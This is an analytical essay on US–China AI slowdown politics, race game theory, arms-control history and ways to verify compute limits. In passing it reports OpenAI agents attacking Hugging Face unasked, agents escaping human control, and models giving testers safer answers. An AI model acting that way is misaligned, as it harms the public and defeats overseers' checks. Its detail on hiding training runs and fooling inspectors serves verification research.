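President Trump said in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). That week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Together, these claims make a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that slows both countries. How much weaker depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is.

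### The slowdown statements of September 2026

That month, the leaders of the competing AI companies began to say that they should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

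On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalled that as recently as January Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had, since about the summer, been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

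Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is, without halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these, Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access.

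Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Altman wrote in a post the next day that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", ABC News reported. He said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, but that companies needed Washington's help with international coordination, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Amodei argued that China limits his slowdown plan, because democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If the lead is six months, American companies have six months to work on safety. A longer lead would give them more time, which is also why Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, a request quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

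China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and Chinese experts told Qi that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. They have reason to find the plan unappealing. It would have China join a slowdown while aiming to keep China behind, and it offers China little in return except a lower risk of disaster.

Americans were suspicious too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Vice President Vance said companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and objected to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks said companies that believed their models were dangerous could simply slow down.

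Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Delay costs money, so this is some evidence of sincerity. But a six-week delay probably fits within the American lead, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if slowing down meant losing that lead.

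### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

The strongest argument that AI could give one country a decisive advantage combines cyberattacks with AI's growing role in AI research. A country whose models find flaws in enemy systems faster than the enemy can repair them could disable weapons and power grids. If those models also design better successors, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", and wrote that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

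Bauschard objects that this treats national power as a single ranking. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, and China may be stronger in some of these regardless of who has the best model. A country can lead in scientific discovery and trail in robotics, and its best model may be overtaken within weeks. A lead matters when it creates a specific gap that the other side cannot counter, such as an attack its defences cannot detect.

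Amodei's side could reply that sufficiently advanced AI would also help build the factories and find the minerals, but Bauschard asks why anyone should assume a government would still control a system that powerful. The more decisive the advantage, the harder it is to believe that the winner could safely hold it. Such an advantage might also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting lead.

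### Would slowing down lose the lead?

China's best models are only months behind, so the United States would very likely lose its lead in model quality if it paused for long. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised developers to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), though his company sells the chips they use.

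Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important American lead is in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American company could match its rival's research computing with less than a third of its own and use the rest for safety work and customers.

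Racing also causes delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead built by racing may not last either, because a rival that steals a model's weights closes most of the gap almost immediately, and developers need time to protect the weights.

If China's government pooled its companies' computers for one project while American companies kept competing, the computing gap between the two countries' leading projects would narrow. Smuggled chips would narrow it further. Parrack considers both possibilities and still thinks the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow its research.

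Even if the American lead gives developers time to work on safety, that time may be too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful developers can do in the time available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he supports safety talks with China and continued export controls. If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, Amodei's plan doesn't allow enough time.

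### Can rivals trust each other to slow down?

Neither government gave the other much reason to expect restraint. Before the September summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". 凤凰网 reported Amodei's warning that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back because it believed China would do the same, and China did not. He therefore wanted strict verification.

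Rivals can sometimes cooperate out of self-interest, even without trust. An AI agent that escaped human control could damage Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, so China would have its own reasons to slow down if it thought such an escape likely. Lifland wants the United States to pause its research first, to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. If he is wrong about China's response, the United States will have lost part of its lead.

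In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China would object most to a deal that left it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to hold China back ("throttling") to encourage a mutual deal. If the United States carried out the threat, China could retaliate by cutting off minerals that American industry needs. They are probably right about China's main objection, which also applies to Amodei's plan.

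### A worked example

The case for racing depends heavily on the risk of disaster, as a simple game with invented numbers illustrates. Two countries each choose whether to race or pace themselves. A country gets 10 points for winning alone, 6 for sharing the lead and 2 for falling behind, and each loses 100 in a disaster. If both pace themselves, they share the lead with no risk of disaster. If both race, they also share the lead, but the risk is higher than if only one does.

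Suppose the risk is 1% if one country races and 1.6% if both do. A country that races while its rival paces has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100, for an average payoff of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. The table gives one country's average payoff for each pair of choices, first at these risks and then at 5% and 8%.

| Risk of disaster | This country's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
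| 1% if one races, 1.6% if both do | Pace | 6 | 0.98 |
| | Race | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| 5% if one races, 8% if both do | Pace | 6 | −3.1 |
| | Race | 4.5 | −2.5 |

At the lower risks, racing gives a country a better result whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 4.3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had paced themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation the sceptics describe. A promise to slow down does not help, because each country gains by breaking it.

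At the higher risks, a country that expects its rival to pace itself does better by doing the same, since 6 is more than 4.5. Mutual pacing is then stable because neither side gains by cheating. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because minus 2.5 is slightly better than minus 3.1. The two countries could therefore end up both pacing themselves or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

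At the higher risks, a country would not need much trust in its rival, because pacing is the better bet if it sees at least a 29% chance that the rival will pace itself too. The game changes from one kind to the other when the risk from a single racing country passes about 3.6%. People who work on AI disagree widely about the real figure. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic saw a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, though he did not attribute that danger to racing alone.

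Cooperation looks easier than it is if we assume that each government controls its companies and that both know the risks. If Washington believed the higher risk figures and Beijing the lower ones, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would do better to race as well. Cooperation therefore depends on convincing both governments of the danger.

The game also assumes that countries that pace themselves share the lead equally. If a deal froze the American lead, China might get only 2 from it, while racing alone would give China 4.5 even at the higher risk, if racing won it the lead. China would prefer second place only if it believed that its racing carried a risk above about 7.3%. Goldstein and Salib's objection is therefore serious even if China takes the danger seriously.

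Governments choose repeatedly whether to cooperate or race, so each could respond to cheating by racing again. That threat gives both countries a reason to keep a deal, which makes cooperation easier than it looks when they are assumed to choose only once. The threat is weaker if cheating once is enough to win a decisive lead.

### An older model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams choose how many precautions to take. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.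 Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the others, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that makes a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by that cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The same cut adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

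When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but in the model hostility can matter as much as technology.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the same two hostile teams know how capable each is, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. American and Chinese developers are closer to this case because they can compare their models on public benchmarks. Secrecy is not an easy remedy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can interfere with the trust needed for an agreement.

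A weakness of the worked example is that it assumes little enmity. A country that falls behind loses only 8 of the 110 points between winning alone and disaster, which is an enmity of about 0.07 on their measure. If a government thought a rival's victory was half as bad as a disaster, falling behind would be worth minus 45. At the higher risks, it would then need to be about 97% sure that its rival would pace itself, instead of 29%. A politician who describes defeat by China as a catastrophe therefore makes a deal harder to reach, even if China's honesty hasn't changed.

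### Cooperation that gives little away

Rivals can still cooperate where neither gains from the other's failure. Examples include the incident channel and human control of nuclear decisions. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI, so they could compare ways of recognising dangerous requests without discussing how to train a better model. They could also share evidence of how AI agents escape control, which might bring their estimates of the risk closer together.

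Cooperation is harder on some subjects that seem harmless. OpenAI has called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new vulnerabilities, but a government that reveals a software flaw also gives up a possible weapon. Protecting model weights from criminals would benefit both countries, but the same protection would also block each country's spies from stealing the other's weights.

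Officials also fear that shared safety research will improve a rival's models. The fear is reasonable, since training from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's wishes, helped turn language models into popular commercial assistants. Sacks said that giving up some performance for reliability was good business. An agent that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an army.

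Much safety research is already public, and Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Governments could start with work that would least improve a rival's capabilities, such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and leave training methods until later.

Making AI safer can also make racing more tempting. If shared research halved the higher risks in the worked example, to 2.5% and 4%, a country racing against a pacing rival would get 7.25 instead of 4.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. If the two countries had been racing anyway, each would do better, going from about minus 2.5 to 1.8. But if they had been pacing themselves, the same research could lead them to start racing, and each would fall from 6 to 1.8. Shared safety research is therefore most valuable when the countries have not slowed down, as is the case now.

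### What earlier rivals agreed, and why

Rivals have accepted limits before, though seldom while one of them expected to win. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, because under the American plan it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans kept theirs for an unspecified time. The two sides never reached a deal, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. China could see a slowdown that preserves the American lead as a similar offer.

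The first major limit, in 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about radioactive fallout gave Washington and Moscow a reason to agree, and they lost little because they could still test underground. China, which had no bomb yet, refused to join and tested one the next year. In 1972 the two superpowers limited missile defences. By then their arsenals were roughly balanced, and each feared that the other's defences would only force it to build more missiles.

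These agreements show that rival governments can recognize when a race is pointless. They give less reason to expect cooperation when one side still hopes to win, as both the United States and China may. The superpowers also took decades to agree to deep cuts, after building tens of thousands of warheads, while AI developers release new models every few months.

The ban on biological weapons, also from 1972, supports the sceptics' doubts about trust. The United States had already given up its programme, partly because officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own. AI is harder still, because neither government regards AI as a weapon it can do without.

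The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was more successful. Countries agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. American officials expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to comply. China joined in 1991. Goldstein and Salib's plan also relies on a threat, like the trade restrictions, but a deal on AI would probably need an equivalent of the payments too.

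The comparison with ozone fails mainly because countries gave up less to protect the ozone layer. Refrigerators work about as well with a different coolant, and nobody expected the old one to provide a military advantage. The improvements that make a frontier AI model dangerous often also make it valuable, and no safer substitute is available. Scientists had also measured the hole in the ozone layer before governments signed the treaty, whereas estimates of catastrophic risk from AI still range from negligible to higher than any in the worked example.

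## Whether states could check each other's compliance

Governments that distrust each other may still accept limits on AI if each can find out in time whether the other is cheating. With today's methods, they could probably find a very large secret data centre, but they could not reliably tell what a known one is computing. They also could not check most of what the United States and China agreed in 2026. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell who is complying.

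### What each kind of agreement needs

An agreement to share information needs little checking. If China warns of an escaped AI agent, American officials can look for it at the addresses China gives them. Silence is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened or that the other side hid an incident. But a government that gets no warning is no worse off than it would be without the agreement.

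Aligned rules need more checking. If both countries required companies to test, before release, whether a model would help with biological weapons, each would want to know that the other's companies had run the test, that the model had passed, and that they had released the same model they tested. Foreign testers can question a public model, but a dishonest developer might recognise them and have the model give them safer answers. They cannot question a model that a company keeps for internal use.

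Limits on training are the hardest to check, because a government has to show that something did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the developer made its models in the way it declared, whether those models follow the rules, whether any known data centre did undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. Anyone who cheats will choose the violation least likely to be noticed, so poor checks on any one of these questions make the whole scheme weak.

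### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose a treaty banned unapproved training above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Nvidia's H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, some 40% of its theoretical maximum. A run of that size would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

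In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that each H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling. The site would therefore use about 46 megawatts, as much as 39,000 American homes use. Newer chips would reduce this to perhaps 29 megawatts.

Cooling equipment makes a large data centre hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt limit rests on that single analysis, and intelligence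 agencies may do better.

A developer could also hide the chips inside a large factory, where the extra electricity might go unnoticed. Parshall assumes the factory would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips. On that assumption, only around fifty American industrial sites could hide even 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could visit all of them.

### Why a compute threshold weakens

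These figures are for a developer that is in a hurry, uses today's algorithms and trains in one place. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the run is much harder to find.

| How the developer trains | H100 chips | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 46 megawatts |
| One site, two years | 4,000 | 6 megawatts |
| One site, 100 days, after two years of better algorithms | 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
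| 16-chip sites, 100 days | 29,000 across 1,800 sites | 26 kilowatts per site |

A developer could stay below the 10-megawatt limit by using fewer chips for longer. Parshall calculates that under a strict treaty, a run of up to about two years would still be worth starting, but a run started later with better methods would overtake anything longer.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Parshall uses a current rate of about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a developer could match the original model after two years with a ninth of the computation, well below the treaty's threshold. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would have to monitor many more companies and universities. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that monitoring known chips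 cannot rule out such research in small secret data centres.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the sites do not need very fast connections. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence, would leave clusters below 16 H100s unregistered. It also sets a memory limit, because every site must hold the whole model. A developer that complied with the limit would have to train a smaller model for longer, so it would need at least 1,800 sites.

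A training threshold also misses the computation that developers use afterwards. A developer could stop just below 10^26 operations, then improve the model by training it further on particular skills or running it for longer on each problem. The draft treaty sets a separate, much lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training. Limiting how long a model runs to answer questions is harder, because an ordinary commercial chatbot uses the same chips in the same way.

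Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed threshold can work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences. This aim is reasonable, but it means a treaty would need regular revision, which is slow even among friendly governments.

### Finding the chips

Tracking new chips is fairly easy because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could record each new chip's path from the factory to a data centre.

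The main gap in verification is the chips already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. If these were all H100s, they would be enough for more than thirty training runs of the size above at once.

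A registry also needs someone to check that the chips are where the owner says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. Shipping documents are cheap to check but easy to forge. Inspections are more effective, though a determined smuggler can still deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending servers to China and setting up non-working replicas, with copied serial numbers, for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines work. Inspectors could also demand that an owner deliver a randomly chosen chip within a day or two.

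Chips can also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. An evader could use an unusually fast line to make a distant chip seem closer, or take over the server. The method cannot locate chips that are still in boxes. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

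The American chip industry's trade association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, though it is unclear whether the Chip Security Act is among them.

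These measures would let Washington check on its own exports but would not let China check on the United States. China would have little reason to trust location data from servers that Nvidia runs, and the scheme would not cover chips that Chinese companies make.

### Finding the data centres

Satellites are the easiest way to look for data centres in another country, since they need no permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both ordinary and infrared satellite images as feasible within a year. But the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and a government can deliberately hide one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the seabed would be a difficult place for a site with 100,000 H100s, mainly because the hardware needs so much hands-on maintenance.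 An ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A determined government might therefore be able to hide the 29,000-chip site from satellites, though it would be hard.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. A site with 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 homes, day and night. Most businesses use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with such a steady load.

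Parshall also cites a precedent from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This method would not detect a secret data centre that pays for its power. A data centre could also generate its own power or share a meter with a larger customer. Parshall estimates that finding sites that share a meter would in many cases require about 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety agency makes.

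Power monitoring is a promising way for a government to catch companies that break the rules at home. It is much less useful for checking another government, which controls its own utilities and could withhold or falsify their records.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to establish what it is computing, which the chips could record themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024, and a government could attack chips in its possession with far more resources than most hackers have. Replacing four million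 H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion.

Some researchers want chips that block forbidden work. These would enforce a treaty as well as verify compliance, but few governments would want to depend on chips that a rival might be able to switch off.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing data centres. Network taps would record data passing between chips, and power meters would show roughly how much work the chips had done. Inspectors could then rerun random pieces of the declared training and see whether the results matched. If the declared work explained only 70% of the power, the owner would have to account for the rest. A small secret project could still go undetected within the margin of error, and a developer might fake the records of a run that never happened. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording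 traffic on the line between the data centre and the outside world, which would require far fewer devices than a tap on every chip. Someone would still have to check the recordings against what the owner declared.

None of these technical methods is ready for use between hostile governments. Baker and colleagues think they could work after much more research and testing, but that work has received little funding. One grant programme gave $4.1 million in 2024 for a leading type of monitoring device.

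### Whistleblowers and spies

Governments could start using human sources much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Any of them might report a violation or unintentionally reveal evidence of one in an interview. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention could not do because it provided for no inspections. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark R. Warner.

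A government can reduce the risk of leaks by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely. This will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that the government cannot silence them without the inspectors noticing. An authoritarian government might agree to the meetings but still frighten the employees into saying nothing.

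Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the other side's consent. They are probably the best existing way to find a secret AI project. But other countries may not believe an accusation based on intelligence, and the accuser may be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

### Checking without giving away secrets

An inspector who can confirm how a company trained a model may also learn how to copy it. In a military data centre, the inspector might learn about weapons or war plans. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show that a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

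One proposal is to let inspectors get an answer without seeing the data behind it. Baker and colleagues describe a secure room in which the inspecting government supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected government controls everything that leaves. The company brings in its model, the computers run an agreed test, and only a short result such as "pass" comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using a chip feature that lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. But Anthropic and the institute were already partners, and rivals would worry much more about hidden flaws in the equipment.

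Governments could also limit the information they ask each other to disclose. The location and number of a company's chips are less sensitive than its models, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments could develop monitoring devices together, since each would find it easier to trust a design that its own experts had examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, discusses how the two countries might do such research.

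These replies are fairly convincing for commercial data centres but not for military ones, because neither government is likely to put its best military model in a room with a rival's computers. But if the treaty exempted military sites, either government could move all 29,000 chips to an army base.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires states to list the type, quantity and location of their nuclear material, and compares the lists with what its inspectors find. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar inventory of data-centre hardware but considers it unlikely in the near term, because no international body has the power to demand one. Counting chips might be easier than measuring nuclear powders and liquids.

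Inspectors can learn much less from counting chips, though. They can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and find traces of undeclared work, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to forecast the weather, so AI inspectors would need continuous records as well as visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards also cannot find smuggled chips with radiation detectors.

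Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with hidden sites too. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared. It then began to use a wider range of information about each country, and in the early 2000s it found undeclared enrichment plants in Iran. It has often relied on tips from national intelligence agencies, and an AI inspectorate would probably have to do the same.

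### Which of today's commitments could governments check?

| Commitment | What another government could check now | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration: continue dialogue and research | Who attends meetings and supports joint research | Whether a country is doing enough, since the text sets no minimum |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Whether anyone answers a test call | Whether the other side reports every serious incident |
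| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Public doctrine, and whatever spies can learn | How the command system actually works |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Very little | Whether a person made the decision or merely approved it |
| Companies' Seoul pledges | Whether a company has published a safety framework | Whether it follows the framework inside the company |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Only what the companies or their auditors publish | Whether the controls work |

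The understanding on military operations is probably the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for human approval can look the same from the outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step the day after an inspection. Compliance with the incident channel is easier to check, because victims notice many incidents themselves. If American hospitals traced an attack to an escaped Chinese AI agent and Beijing had sent no warning, Washington would at least have reason to ask why.

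The best methods available today are good at finding large data centres, but no current US–China commitment concerns the size or number of data centres. The two governments could agree to exchange lists of their AI data centres above, for example, 50 megawatts. Each could check the other's list against satellite images without sending inspectors, and would reveal little that its rival could not already find out. The lists would not limit anyone's training, but if a large site were missing from one of them, the other government could ask about that site.
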